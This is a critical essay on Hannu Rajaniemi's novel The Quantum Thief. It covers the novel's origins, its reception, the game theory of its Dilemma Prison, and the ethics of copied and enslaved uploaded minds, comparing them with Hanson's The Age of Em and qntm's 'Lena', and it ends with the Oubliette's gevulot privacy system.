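# Hannu Rajaniemi's The Quantum Thief: copied minds, enslaved uploads and privacy on Mars

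## The novel, its author and its world

*The Quantum Thief* (2010) is the first novel by the Finnish writer Hannu Rajaniemi. It begins a trilogy about a gentleman thief, Jean le Flambeur, and was followed by *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014). The story takes place in the Solar System several centuries after a technological singularity. Futurists use that term for a point at which technology starts to change the world faster than people can foresee or follow, usually because minds more capable than ours do the inventing.

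In Rajaniemi's future, an upload is a human mind scanned from a brain and run as software, which makes it easy to copy. The characters call an uploaded mind, or a copy of one, a *gogol*. Most gogols work for an owner who can duplicate, edit or delete them. The name alludes to Nikolai Gogol's novel *Dead Souls* (1842), in which a swindler buys serfs who have died but still count as property on paper.

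In a 2012 interview, Geek Chocolate's *Hannu Rajaniemi*, the author said his premise supposes that uploading arrives before full artificial intelligence, or that such intelligence proves unachievable. Human beings, with human motives, would then have to live in "a digital world that is completely incompatible with normal human values". He meant the grimmer parts of the setting as an answer to the wilder hopes of transhumanists, who expect technology to carry us past the limits of the human body and lifespan.

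### Rajaniemi before 2010

Rajaniemi comes from Ylivieska, a town in north-western Finland. According to Finland Abroad's *Hannu Rajaniemi aims at world domination*, the local library made him its customer of the year in 1986 after he had borrowed every science book he could. He studied mathematics at Oulu and Cambridge and finished a PhD in mathematical physics at Edinburgh in 2006. His subject was string theory, but he had already decided to leave it. He recalled in Locus' *Hannu Rajaniemi* (2014) that he and a fellow student, Sam Halliday, preferred applying mathematics to practical problems. They started a consultancy, ThinkTank Maths, whose clients included the European Space Agency and the UK Ministry of Defence.

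Rajaniemi began to write seriously in 2002, during his PhD, as a member of Writers' Bloc, an Edinburgh group that included the novelists Charles Stross and Alan Campbell. In *Hannu Rajaniemi*, a November 2010 SciFiNow interview, he remembered the group's criticism as harsh but professional. Writing in English, his second language, also helped, because he felt less attached to his work and could treat plot and dialogue as techniques to learn.

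John Jarrold, a literary agent, noticed one of Rajaniemi's stories in 2005, but a spam filter held up their collaboration until 2008, when Jarrold asked whether he had any ideas for a novel. Rajaniemi had been tinkering with a manuscript for about three years. He got fed up with it, took an older idea out of a drawer and wrote one chapter. In October 2008 the British publisher Gollancz offered him a three-book contract on the strength of that chapter, which ran to 24 double-spaced pages, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Hannu Rajaniemi*. The story that the first line alone sold the book is false. The contract intimidated him, and he responded by writing an outline containing, he told SciFiNow, "every single idea I could cram into it". The outline was too big for one novel, so he expanded it into three. This may explain some of the crowding that reviewers later complained about.

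Two of his early stories already deal with the trilogy's main subject. In "Deus Ex Homine" (2005), whose title changes the familiar "god from the machine" to "god from the man", the superhuman mind has a person inside. The narrator used to be "a full-blown transhuman deity" with a liquid metal body and an external brain, according to the opening lines in Gollancz's *Invisible Planets*. Green Man Review's *Hannu Rajaniemi’s Collected Fiction* describes the story as being about the desperately human needs of people touched by a "God Plague".

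"His Master's Voice", which the magazine *Interzone* published in the same month as the book deal, comes much closer to the novel. The full text is in *Pwning Tomorrow* (2015), an anthology from the digital rights organisation EFF. The narrator is a dog with enhanced intelligence. Its owner, Shimoda Takeshi, lives on an old oil rig and has illegally made a second version of himself. He used a genetic algorithm to generate ten thousand variations on his own mind, picked the one most like the son he could love, and printed a body for it. People had earlier copied themselves without limit, filling every machine with spare minds, and the dog's tutor explains the resulting panic with an analogy: "Imagine that your Place had a thousand dogs, but only one Ball." The law now allows one copy per person. VecTech, which invented the copying process, enforces the law with watermarks inside people's minds,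 similar to the copy protection once used on music files. The second Takeshi does not want to be an illegal copy and reports the first, who is sentenced to have his severed head kept in cold storage in Antarctica for 314 years. The dog and a cat set out to steal the head back.

"His Master's Voice" has a copied mind, a corporation with property rights in it, and a heist to free it. The dog mentions in half a sentence that the getaway plane is flown by a "lobotomised" and illegal copy of a 21st-century fighter pilot. The pilot is effectively a gogol, though the story doesn't use the word. The animals risk everything to free one copied man while using another as an autopilot, and nobody in the story remarks on it. Rajaniemi told Geek Chocolate that "Deus Ex Homine" does not belong to the universe of the novels, while "His Master's Voice" perhaps has "quite a lot of overlap in terms of ideas".

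### A thief who cannot stop, and something left to steal

The plot grew out of a prison that Rajaniemi imagined after reading Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a study of how cooperation can emerge among selfish players. The prison would use this effect to reform its inmates. He then needed a sympathetic criminal to put in it, and went back to a childhood favourite, Arsène Lupin, the gentleman burglar whom the French writer Maurice Leblanc created in 1905.

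When Rajaniemi reread Leblanc's stories, Lupin struck him as already a kind of posthuman. Lupin invented his own name and, by Rajaniemi's estimate in Locus, assumes more than a hundred others across the series, at one point disguising himself as the head of the police unit that is hunting him. He also keeps trying to reform. After a scheme goes wrong and someone he loves gets hurt, he joins the Foreign Legion or retires, but he ends up trapped in the Lupin persona again. Leblanc's hero can change only his face and his papers, and Rajaniemi wanted to know whether such a man could finally stop being Lupin if, after a singularity, he could edit his own memories.

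The first chapter raises this doubt almost at once. In *The Quantum Thief (Excerpt)* (Reactor, 2011), released by the American publisher, le Flambeur relives scraps of his past as he escapes. One of them shows a young man in an ordinary jail, with a split lip, reading about a thief "with the name of a flower". A lupin is a flower, so le Flambeur built himself out of Leblanc's books. A few pages later, when he knows he should keep quiet in front of his rescuer, he reports that "the flower man in me has to speak, and I cannot stop him". The thief's opponent, the young detective Isidore Beautrelet, also comes from Leblanc, who used the same name for him in the novel *The Hollow Needle*. The surname le Flambeur, "the gambler", probably comes from Jean-Pierre Melville's film *Bob le Flambeur* (1956).

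A society that can manufacture or copy anything leaves a thief little to steal. Rajaniemi took his solution, and the novel's title, from quantum physics. Nobody can perfectly copy an arbitrary quantum state, so quantum information could stay scarce, and therefore valuable, when everything else is free.

### The powers and the plot

Most of Earth is a ruin by the time the novel begins. Four societies matter to the story, and they differ most clearly in what they think of copying minds.

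| Society | Where | Who they are | Copying minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobornost | Inner Solar System | A collective of uploads; copies of seven Founders rule it | Copies freely and puts the copies to work |
| Zoku | Saturn, with a colony on Mars | Communities descended from online gaming guilds, linked by quantum entanglement | Opposes it |
| Oubliette | A city that walks across Mars on giant legs | People in bodies, who guard their privacy and spend time as money | Abhors the theft of minds, though it moves its own citizens' minds between bodies |
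| Oort | The comets at the edge of the Solar System | Descendants of Finnish settlers, with ships of ice and gods from Finnish myth | Stands apart, though Mieli serves a Sobornost master |

The last column does not show a difficulty in the Oubliette's case. Citizens whose Time runs out die, and the city puts their minds into machine bodies, the Quiet, to work for it until they have earned more Time. Deighton (2012), in *The Quantum Thief by Hannu Rajaniemi*, a review that *Interzone* first ran in 2010, observed that this differs only in degree from the enslavement the citizens fear. The difference is considerable, since the Quiet get their lives back, but the objection is fair.

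The story begins in the Dilemma Prison, a Sobornost jail among the asteroids that share Neptune's orbit. Copies of the inmates play games of trust and betrayal against each other there, and die when they lose. Mieli, a warrior from Oort, gets herself arrested to reach le Flambeur and breaks out with one copy of him, leaving several million others behind. She serves the pellegrini, a copy of one of the Founders, who wants a thief for a job of her own. Le Flambeur receives a body on loan and finds that many of his memories are missing. An earlier self hid them in the Oubliette on Mars, so he and Mieli go there.

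In the city, Isidore Beautrelet helps the tzaddikim, vigilantes with unusual powers, to catch gogol pirates, who kill citizens and steal their minds. A rich client hires him after a letter appears inside a house that no one could have entered. The case concerns the arrival of le Flambeur, but Isidore also discovers that the tzaddikim serve the zoku colony and that hidden rulers, the cryptarchs, have been rewriting the whole city's memories. The cryptarchs are controlled by the King of Mars, who was supposedly overthrown in a revolution and is another copy of Jean le Flambeur.

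The King falls, but le Flambeur does not recover all his memories, because his earlier self locked them behind a revolver, and opening the lock would mean killing several old friends. He leaves Mars with Mieli and a mysterious box.

### Publication and first reviews

Gollancz published the novel in Britain on 30 September 2010, and Tor Books followed in the United States on 10 May 2011. Expectations were high well before publication. The agent's page of advance praise, Jarrold (2010), *Reviews for THE QUANTUM THIEF by Hannu Rajaniemi*, opens with Charles Stross, who found it hard to admit that Rajaniemi was "better at this stuff than I am". Stross belonged to the same writing group as Rajaniemi, but critics without that tie were nearly as warm. Gary K. Wolfe, in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Hannu Rajaniemi*, thought the novel likely to be the most important debut in science fiction that year. Eric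 Brown, in *The Guardian*, called it "a brilliant debut".

The critic and novelist Adam Roberts predicted that the novel would win awards, and it did respectably, though a little less well than he expected. It was a finalist for the 2011 Locus Award for best first novel, came third for the John W. Campbell Memorial Award the same year, and in 2012 won Finland's Tähtivaeltaja Award for the best science fiction book published in Finnish.

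Nearly all reviewers, including those who loved the book, complained that it explains almost nothing. Brown noted the absence of convenient explanations for the lazy reader. Wolfe listed more than a dozen inventions from the opening chapters that arrive with "scarcely an appositional phrase, let alone an infodump, in sight". Roberts (2011) included the novel in *Adam Roberts’ 10 Best SF Novels of 2010* but found long stretches "rather too chewy". In the first chapter, for example, Rajaniemi explains the Sobornost in half a line, as the upload collective that rules the inner system, and introduces the word *gogol* in a passing joke about sex, without defining it.

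Even John Clute, who had been reviewing science fiction since the 1960s, was unsure what gogols were, writing in Strange Horizons (2010) that they "seem to be clones and/or avatars". He found that many of the novel's names make sense once they are looked up. *Zoku* is Japanese for a family or tribe, *sobornost* is Russian for a spiritual community, and an oubliette is a French dungeon with its only door in the ceiling, which is an odd name for free citizens to give their home. Clute enjoyed this and compared the book to a memory theatre, an imaginary building in which each object on the wall stands for something to remember, but he also thought that it left the novel "more device than story". Deighton similarly thought that some incidents seemed to be there to fill in background when the plot did not need them. The plot does help orient a lost reader because, as Sauve (2010) pointed out in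 *The Quantum Thief, Hannu Rajaniemi*, the underlying heist is entirely traditional.

The critics differed more over what kind of book it was. Roberts called the science rigorous. Clute denied that the novel was hard science fiction, a term he thought should mean "the testing of propositions". He argued that in this novel a thing becomes true as soon as it has a name, and that Rajaniemi, though a physicist, never means the physics as physics. Rajaniemi himself told the interviewer Preston Grassmann in 2011 that he had not been trying to write hard science fiction. He said he took "speculative rigour" from his training, by which he meant working hard at the consequences of his starting assumptions. He also told Jewell, in *Author Interview*, that a writer may take liberties with reality but should then stay true to the assumptions "even if it's painful".

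By that standard, the physics is mostly background, and the book should be judged on its social inventions. Clute and Deighton judged gevulot, the system through which citizens of the Oubliette control what others may see and remember of them, differently. Clute found it more and more convincing as the novel went on, and suspected that something like it might have a real future. Deighton noticed that people who can veil themselves at will still talk and behave much as we do, so Rajaniemi seems not to have explored how gevulot would change them. Deighton conceded, though, that a faithful version might have been unintelligible.

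## Gogols and the Sobornost: what the novel says about copying minds

The opening chapter of *The Quantum Thief* contains most of the trilogy's argument about copied minds. Jean le Flambeur stands naked in a glass cell with a gun. A warmind, a mind built for combat, floats in the next cell. It has hundreds of human eyes on stalks and has already shot him fourteen thousand times. They shoot each other, le Flambeur feels the bullet go through his head, and then he wakes up to play again.

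### How the Dilemma Prison works

The two are playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can cooperate by holding fire or defect by shooting. *The Quantum Thief* (Rajaniemi, 2010) ranks the outcomes but puts no numbers on them. A player who holds fire while the other shoots does worst. If both shoot, "it hurts a little", and if neither does, both do well. But each player has an incentive to shoot whatever the other does, so two players who follow their own interest end up worse off than two who hold fire.

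The guards, immortal minds called Archons, change the game's setting. On some days the inmates are soldiers in opposing trenches or suspects under interrogation, and on others they race cars at each other and decide whether to swerve. Le Flambeur calls these forms of the same game, but the car version, which game theorists call chicken, is a different one because its worst result comes when both players defect.

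The cells form a grid in which every inmate has four neighbours. Le Flambeur has copies of the warmind on two sides, a silent woman on the third and another le Flambeur on the fourth. Each game adds to his score. An inmate who has outscored the neighbours at the end of a round wins, and the losers are erased and replaced with copies of the winner. The Archons also change each mind a little each time they revive it, and le Flambeur notices "a rough edge" in his own.

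This is evolution by natural selection, with copying as reproduction and the Archons' edits as mutation. The Archons claim that it will eventually turn any prisoner into a "rehabilitated cooperator". That claim seems exaggerated, because a prisoner who loses learns nothing. He stops existing, and a better-behaved prisoner takes his cell. The population may reform even though most of the individual prisoners don't.

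The novel gives no payoffs, so this example uses the usual textbook ones to illustrate when the method would work. A player who shoots someone who holds fire gets 5 points, and the victim gets 0. If both hold fire, each gets 3, and if both shoot, each gets 1. In a round, everyone plays ten games against each of four neighbours, and then every cell goes to the highest scorer among its occupant and the occupant's neighbours. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won the computer tournaments in Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, is to cooperate in the first game and then do whatever the other player did last. If everyone plays tit-for-tat, everyone scores 120.

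If a defector who always shoots replaces one inmate, it wins 5 points once against each neighbour, who shoots back after that.

| | Defector's score | Score of each neighbour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours retaliate | 4 × (5 + 9 × 1) = 56 | 9 × 1 + 3 × 30 = 99 | A neighbour's copy replaces the defector |
| Neighbours never retaliate | 4 × 10 × 5 = 200 | 0 + 3 × 30 = 90 | The defector takes all four cells |

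The neighbours win in the top row because they score well against one another, even though each loses to the defector head to head. With *n* games per round, the defector scores 4*n* + 16 and each neighbour 10*n* − 1, so the defector wins if there are one or two games and loses 28 to 29 if there are three. In the chapter, le Flambeur seems to meet each neighbour once before the Archons compare scores. That would favour the shooters, unless inmates carry grudges from one round to the next, as the warmind evidently does.

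### The enemy that looks like you

The bottom row of the table describes the All-Defector, the Prison's monster. A fellow inmate once told le Flambeur that it never cooperates and gets away with it because it always appears to you as yourself. In the fourth cell, le Flambeur meets what looks like another copy of himself, lounging by a swimming pool with a Leblanc novel in his lap. The double offers to help him catch up with the warmind. Relieved for the first time that round, le Flambeur walks over, points a finger instead of his gun and says that he cooperates, and the double shoots him.

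Le Flambeur had a decent reason to relax, because an exact copy of you in the same position will reason as you do and make the same decision. You cannot shoot him while he holds fire, so either you both cooperate and get 3 points each, or you both defect and get 1 each. Cooperating is therefore in your own interest as well as his.

The All-Defector leaves this reasoning intact but exploits its assumption that you can recognise a copy when you see one. Suppose that a player with your face is a true copy with probability *p* and otherwise the All-Defector. If you shoot, you get 1 point either way. If you hold fire, you get 3 points from a true copy and nothing from the impostor, an average of 3*p*. On these payoffs, holding fire is still better on average if *p* is more than one in three, so a single impostor among millions of inmates is no reason to start shooting. But the Prison multiplies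 winners. One All-Defector surrounded by trusting neighbours becomes five after a round, and *p* falls as it spreads. If everyone ends up shooting everyone, each inmate scores 40 instead of the 120 that used to be normal.

The Archons' editing also undermines the argument. Le Flambeur is startled that his double knows things about the warmind's brain that he doesn't, and the double answers that it has "been around". The answer is plausible because real copies in the Prison do develop different memories and slightly different minds. Two genuine le Flambeurs might therefore choose differently, and Rajaniemi leaves open the hard question of how alike they would have to be for the argument to hold.

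Le Flambeur takes the All-Defector for a glitch. In the epilogue, one of the Founders explains that the Archons created it and that it got out of the Prison with le Flambeur and Mieli. Its goal becomes clear only in the sequels.

### Seven Founders and a trillion subjects

The Archons work for the Sobornost. Le Flambeur describes its seven Founders as "god-kings with a trillion subjects" and says he used to go drinking with them. Each Founder now exists as many copies, which form a copy-clan. Rajaniemi writes the copies' names in lower case, so a pellegrini is a copy of the Founder Joséphine Pellegrini.

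The clans specialise. Sumangurus fight, and vasilevs back the pirates who steal minds on Mars. The hsien-kus, copies of a pair of twins, run simulations of the human past. A Founder known as the Engineer-of-Souls designs new types of mind, including the Archons. Stalin used nearly the same phrase for writers, and SciFiNow described the Sobornost as "a Stalinist transhuman upload collective".

The ordinary gogols rank below the clans. A reader who blogs at SelfAwarePatterns concluded that just about every piece of Sobornost technology relies on legions of them as slaves. Dragons, minds not built on a human pattern, are too dangerous to use, so any machine that needs judgement has to have somebody's mind inside it. The owner can reshape that mind for the job. The warmind in the cell next to le Flambeur's, for example, has a rebuilt visual system, so his tricks of posture don't fool it.

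The Founders justify all this with an ideal they call the Great Common Task. The name comes from the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who advocated immortality and the resurrection of every human being, according to The White Review. Fedorov thought that the living owed this to their ancestors and should achieve it through science. Tolstoy and Dostoevsky admired Fedorov, who died in 1903, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Cosmism*. His ideas later gave rise to a movement called Russian Cosmism. In a conversation on e-flux, one speaker traced his idea of immortality to European Christianity, though he held a peculiar version of it.

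The name Sobornost also comes from Russian religious philosophy, where it means a unity that people enter freely, out of love. That makes it a bitterly ironic name for a state that runs on slaves. Clute pointed out in Strange Horizons that an obscure Russian thinker, Ivan Vasil'ev, had discussed the concept, and one of the Founders is named Vasilev.

The essayist Gwern, in *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, considers Russian Cosmism only a minor influence on the books. Rajaniemi told Gwern that he came across it in blog posts in the mid-2000s, one of which cited a translated essay by the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, and that he recalled discussing it with Charles Stross. Stross has claimed that Western transhumanism descends from Cosmism, but Gwern rejects this because hardly anyone in the West could read Fedorov at the relevant time. On this view, Cosmism was useful to Rajaniemi because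 it was unfamiliar, and so gave the Sobornost a morality that readers would not simply recognise as Silicon Valley's.

The ideal also explains the Sobornost's choice of technology. The Sobornost intends never to lose anything again, so it distrusts whatever it cannot back up, and nobody can back up a quantum state. Gwern observes that it rejects quantum technology with religious fervour and uses only what it can copy and keep forever, which permanently enslaves minds to whoever runs them. Orion's Arm's *Book Review* describes the aim more broadly as removing all uncertainty from the universe. The zoku object to copying for reasons the sequels develop.

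### Consent, contentment and rescue

Near the end of the first novel, Mieli gives the pellegrini the right to make gogols of her in exchange for permission to save le Flambeur and the Oubliette, so each of those gogols will wake up remembering that it agreed.

Mieli's agreement binds her copies less clearly than an ordinary contract binds the person who signs it. A woman who signs a contract on Monday has to keep it on Friday, even if she no longer wants to, but she has also had whatever the contract paid her. With copying, one Mieli gets the rescue and the others serve for it. Her consent counts for something if she signed knowing that she might wake up as one of the servants, much as a person can fairly lose a bet. But it is hard to see how it could cover any number of copies, for any purpose, with no end date. Most legal systems refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells herself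 into slavery, even though the person who signs it is the same person who would serve.

Mieli's case is favourable compared with that of gogols who never agreed to be copied. Xuexue, a citizen of the Oubliette, once recruited for an upload camp in the Ordos desert in China. She approached parents in distress, for example after a natural disaster, and persuaded them to let the camp upload their children.

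The first chapter shows how an owner who can edit minds might try to get consent afterwards. Mieli comes back from the Prison unsure whether she or another had been there. She feels an edge in her mind, as if someone had cut and pasted part of it. She could ask the Sobornost hardware in her head to put the feeling away, but decides an Oortian warrior would not do that. The pellegrini then appears, calls her a naughty girl for not using her gifts, and touches her cheek. Mieli's mind becomes "smooth as silk". She nearly cries with relief and waits, ready to obey.

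Mieli was glad when the pellegrini ended her distress, but her gladness is weak evidence that the pellegrini acted as a doctor would. Mieli had refused this exact treatment a minute earlier, and the edit removed the doubt that had made her refuse. That doubt was about being copied, so she also lost part of what she would need to judge the life she was leading. The pellegrini says as much when she tells Mieli that one day she will stop worrying about who is who and realise "that they are all you".

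A mind designed to be content from the start is a harder case, because there was no earlier self whose refusal was overridden. The Archons may be like this, since they seem to enjoy their work. The objection must then be that the designer made a person to fit a purpose. Rajaniemi doesn't pursue this objection in the first novel.

The Founders would defend themselves by saying that they are abolishing death. If death is the worst thing that can happen, some centuries of service may seem a fair exchange for escaping it, particularly if the service helps to bring back everybody else. But the Sobornost could save minds without owning them, by storing its uploads or by running them and leaving them alone. A better defence compares gogols to conscripts in an emergency, though conscripts go home when the war ends, and even the Quiet of the Oubliette earn their way back to ordinary life.

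The Dilemma Prison weakens the defence, because the Sobornost has sworn to lose nobody, yet it erases the losers there after every round. The Founders could reply that erasing a duplicate kills no one while other copies survive. But if duplicates matter that little, archiving one copy of each person would complete the Common Task, and the trillion gogols at work are not there for their own salvation.

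The rescue raises the same problem from the prisoner's side. Mieli tells le Flambeur to count himself lucky, since millions of his copies remain in the Prison. If a person cares only that someone with his character and memories is free, then her raid has saved Jean le Flambeur. But the copies left behind gain nothing from his freedom, and each still faces the next bullet.

The rescue isn't much of a kindness to the copy who left, either. He jokes that the Prison has reformed him and that he can no longer steal. Mieli answers that she will go back for another copy, then, and tells her ship to throw him out. He quickly concedes that he still has some selfish impulses. A worker can usually bargain by threatening to withhold something, but le Flambeur can't, because millions of others could do exactly what he does. He shows other copies no more solidarity than anyone showed him. At the novel's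 climax, he releases an Archon that shuts the King of Mars, another Jean le Flambeur, inside a new Dilemma Prison.

### Copied workers outside the novel

The economist Robin Hanson started from nearly the same technology and arrived at a society that he thinks most of its members would like. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applies standard economics to a world of cheap brain emulations, or "ems". Once many ems compete for jobs, most wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running one. Copies of the same original form a clan, which they trust more than we trust our families, and the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages. Much of the work is done by "spurs", copies that someone makes for a short task and ends or retires afterwards. In Hanson's account, an em sees the end of a spur as choosing not to remember part of itself, rather than as a death.

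The pellegrini would fully agree with that last thought. But Hanson's ems usually have a right to suicide, and those who can veto copies of themselves feel they own their lives more fully. Like the citizens of the Oubliette, most ems fear mind-theft because it can lead to torture and slavery.

Hanson admits that economics does not settle whether ems would be free. He told Gizmodo that supply and demand "doesn't tell you who owns stuff", but he argues that slavery pays little when wages are already close to subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed in a post now on his blog, Bet On It. He argued that human creators would choose which brains to copy and could pick docile ones. An employer could also run a test similar to the novel's Dilemma Prison, making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to do well, and using the results to judge all the other copies.

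In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson used history to answer Caplan's broader claim that all ems would be slaves. Even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority, and harsh control worked best for simple labour such as mining or picking cotton. He expected ems to do complex jobs, where slavery damages motivation, and the first ems to come from successful volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. But he conceded that if slavery were legal and someone enslaved even one productive em, its copies could fill a whole slave sector.

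That concession comes close to describing the Sobornost. The two writers differ more in how far they let an owner alter a mind. Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for more than a limited set of tweaks, so an employer who wants a motivated worker has to treat it tolerably. In the novel, the pellegrini can motivate Mieli by touching her cheek. If minds become as easy to edit as Rajaniemi imagines, Hanson's best economic argument against slavery will be much weaker.

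Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, admires Hanson's book but expects little of it to come true. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he argued that whoever controls a digital person's surroundings could have almost unlimited control over that person. If anyone with a server were allowed to run anyone on it, people could be copied, forced to work and abused without limit, so he wants digital people to have enforceable human rights from the beginning. The Prison, where the Archons decide each morning whether there will be walls, a sun or a war, illustrates his fear well.

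Karnofsky also worries about lock-in. The rulers of a simulated society could program it to return to an earlier state whenever someone threatened their power, and such a regime might never fall. But he thinks the same control could make violence impossible or protect rights permanently, depending on how people set up these societies. In Rajaniemi's novel, people set them up badly several centuries before the story begins.

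The short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer who publishes as qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first successful human brain scan, that of a man named Acevedo. Unlike the novel, it has no Founders. Acevedo begins as a fairly willing worker, but courts rule that he has no right to restrict the use of his scan. He comes to regard the upload as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted, but users keep running them. The article explains in a neutral tone how to keep the copies cooperative, for instance by not telling them that the original has died. The title alludes to a Playboy photograph of Lena Forsén that engineers used for decades, without asking her, to test image processing.

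The problem with consent is even clearer here than in Mieli's bargain. Acevedo's original agreement helps put his copies to work, and his later refusal does not release them.

Many readers debated whether such a scan was possible, and in early 2022 qntm responded with a post titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading". Readers quote it in a Hacker News thread, stickynotememo's *Lena by qntm (2021)*. The post describes a business owner's ideal, in which "all of the humanity of your workforce is abstracted away behind an API" (the interface through which one program sends commands to another). On this reading, the story is about people who already work this way, in warehouses or for delivery apps. One commenter thought language models had made "Lena" obsolete, since nobody would now need simulated humans for office work. Others replied that the story's point never depended on the technology.

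An author's explanation need not settle what a story means. On MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a commenter quoted qntm as saying that readers get an opinion about what a thing is about "but I do too". Another commenter defended fiction that speculates literally about future problems. Gogols support both a metaphorical and a literal reading. Their name alludes to *Dead Souls* and invites a comparison with real labour, but the puzzles about trusting your own double or consenting on behalf of a copy arise only if minds can actually be duplicated.

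Rajaniemi is less direct than qntm about the labour of copied minds. "Lena" stays focused on what the users do to Acevedo, while *The Quantum Thief* follows a famous thief and a Founder's favourite servant and keeps the gogols who run the Sobornost's machines mostly in the background.

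## Privacy in the Oubliette: how gevulot works and how it fails

Anyone in the Oubliette could become a gogol. A thief who learns enough about a citizen can copy her mind and hand the copy to the Sobornost, so keeping secrets protects her mind as well as her reputation.

Rajaniemi told SciFiNow that he began with the enormous amounts of data we already generate, which somebody could collect and misuse. He wondered whether a society could make privacy "the centrepiece of technological design". In the Finland Abroad interview, he called the future of privacy and identity a substantial theme of the book, but described the book as basically an adventurous mystery.

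Gevulot, Hebrew for "borders" or "boundaries", is the Oubliette's system of privacy controls. Clute knew the word only as the name of a kibbutz, and a footnote to his Strange Horizons review credits Abigail Nussbaum with explaining its ordinary meaning.

### Gogol pirates and the vigilantes who hunt them

The detective Isidore Beautrelet's first case in the novel shows how the thieves work. *Teadusliku fantastika tunnused ja ulmeterminite tõlkimine* (Tuulik, 2016), a thesis on translating the book into Estonian, reprints the chapter in English. A chocolatier named Marc Deveraux lies dead in his factory in a pool of chocolate. His wife can't think why anyone would want a chocolatier's mind. Isidore explains that the Sobornost collects specialised minds and is obsessed with the human senses, especially taste and smell.

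Gogol pirates usually rely on social engineering, or tricking people into giving up secrets. They befriend a victim and collect pieces of his gevulot, which may seem unimportant to him, until they know enough for a brute-force attack, in which they try every remaining possibility. Rajaniemi gives no numbers, but suppose that a key of 128 ones and zeros locks a mind, and that a thief can try a billion keys a second. Trying them all would take about 10²² years. Each digit the thief learns halves the number of keys left to try, so a thief who has learned 80 digits needs at most 2⁴⁸ guesses, which would take a little over three days.

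Deveraux's daughter, Élodie, gave his private gevulot keys to her boyfriend, who was a pirate. The keys did not work, so she resorted to an older method that needed none. A virus made the chocolatier's brain cells sensitive to yellow light. Lasers then stimulated them for hours through fibres in his skull, while a program learned to imitate the way they fired. The process killed him. It also bypassed gevulot, which can keep a thief from reading a mind remotely but can't do much against one with physical access to the brain. Élodie stored the stolen mind in the crystal structure of a chocolate dress, which her boyfriend planned to buy from the family shop.

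The boyfriend is a vasilev, and he destroys himself when the tzaddikim catch him. These masked vigilantes take their name from the Hebrew word for righteous people. The one who works with Isidore, the Gentleman, wears a top hat and a smooth metal mask. Mars bans technology from other worlds, according to Deighton, yet the tzaddikim have powers that ordinary citizens lack. Those powers probably come from their backers in the zoku colony. The zoku asked for asylum more than twenty years earlier, during a war they lost to the Sobornost, and have their own reasons for denying the Sobornost more minds.

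### What the city records and who may see it

The city records nearly everything in exomemory, a shared store of experience that Deighton describes as capturing every thought, dream and action. Intelligent matter in the walls, streets and furniture does the recording, and gevulot determines who may retrieve the results. Citizens feel these permissions as an extra sense.

To look something up, a citizen "'blinks", and the answer arrives as if she had always known it. When Isidore 'blinks at Deveraux's body, he recognises the face and knows that the man was married with one daughter. But Deveraux kept the factory so private that when Isidore searches exomemory for the murder, he feels as if he is clutching at air. The same privacy hides the killer, which is why the Gentleman needs a detective.

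Gevulot also affects what people see and hear. Walkers in a park can appear to each other as shimmering fog, and people have to show themselves only in the agoras, the city's public squares. Someone can also talk to one person in a room without another hearing, as Deveraux's widow does when she complains to Isidore about her daughter while the girl sits with them.

Citizens can also send each other memories, called co-memories. The sender places one in the recipient's exomemory, and the recipient remembers the message instead of hearing it. A co-memory can be as small as a name and a face or as large as a whole scene. When the Gentleman opens both hands, Isidore remembers standing in an underground room while doctors try to revive Deveraux, who screams and thrashes until his jaw dislocates. Later, when Élodie attacks Isidore, he gives her the same memory to make her stop, and she turns her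 weapon on herself. The Gentleman tells Isidore that he should not have done it. Gevulot doesn't handle this kind of sharing well, because a person who agrees to receive a memory can't know what is in it until she has it.

Rajaniemi doesn't explain the cryptography. His characters speak of private keys and decryption, and the nearest familiar technique is public-key encryption. Each person has two mathematically linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, and the private key decrypts it. Strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first agreeing on a secret, but anyone who obtains the private key can read the messages too.

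### A conversation in a chocolate shop

Isidore's visit to Siv Lindström, the chocolatier's assistant, shows how two citizens negotiate gevulot in practice. He recognises her because the Gentleman has given him a co-memory of her. As he enters the shop, their Watches exchange standard shopping permissions. She learns that he knows little about chocolate but can afford it, and he glimpses public memories about her and the shop. She hides her emotions behind a perfect display of good service.

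Isidore then studies the chocolate dress through a magnifying glass. The shop's gevulot blurs the image because this counts as an invasion of privacy. He reveals his name, and she 'blinks him and asks him to leave unless he is going to buy something. When he describes how she might have helped the pirates, she closes her gevulot completely, and for a moment she is a blur to him and he is a nonentity to her.

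When Isidore says that she had an affair with Deveraux, she offers him a contract under which nothing they say for the next five minutes will go into his exomemory. He accepts. She tells him about the affair, tastes the dress and realises it isn't the one she and Deveraux made, which gives Isidore the evidence he needs.

Gizmodo's *In “The Quantum Thief,” posthuman gamers and privacy absolutists fight to survive* describes a stronger power than this contract. According to the review, citizens can edit a conversation out of someone's mind, so a couple could forget a fling or a business owner enforce a confidentiality agreement by erasing her partner's memory. Isidore, however, remembers what Lindström told him, and is relieved that the conversation survives only in "the mortal neurons of his mind", where nobody can search for it. That seems a sensible compromise, since he can use what he has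 learned but has no recording to show anyone.

The scene partly supports Deighton's complaint that gevulot barely changes how people behave. Without the Watches, it would just be a detective questioning a nervous shop assistant. But gevulot has left Isidore less able to cope without it. At a party in the zoku colony, where it doesn't operate, he is uneasy because the guests are "actual strangers", and he can't read his girlfriend's mother without the cues he is used to. After a few beers he tells a friendly man all about the chocolatier's murder. The man is a reporter, whose paper notebook and camera get around gevulot. Isidore has had little practice at keeping things private because gevulot normally does it for him.

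The objection still has some force. Two people who can keep a conversation off the record can also deny what they promised in it. A city like this would probably have developed elaborate customs about promises, gossip and apologies, but the chocolatier's case shows little sign of them.

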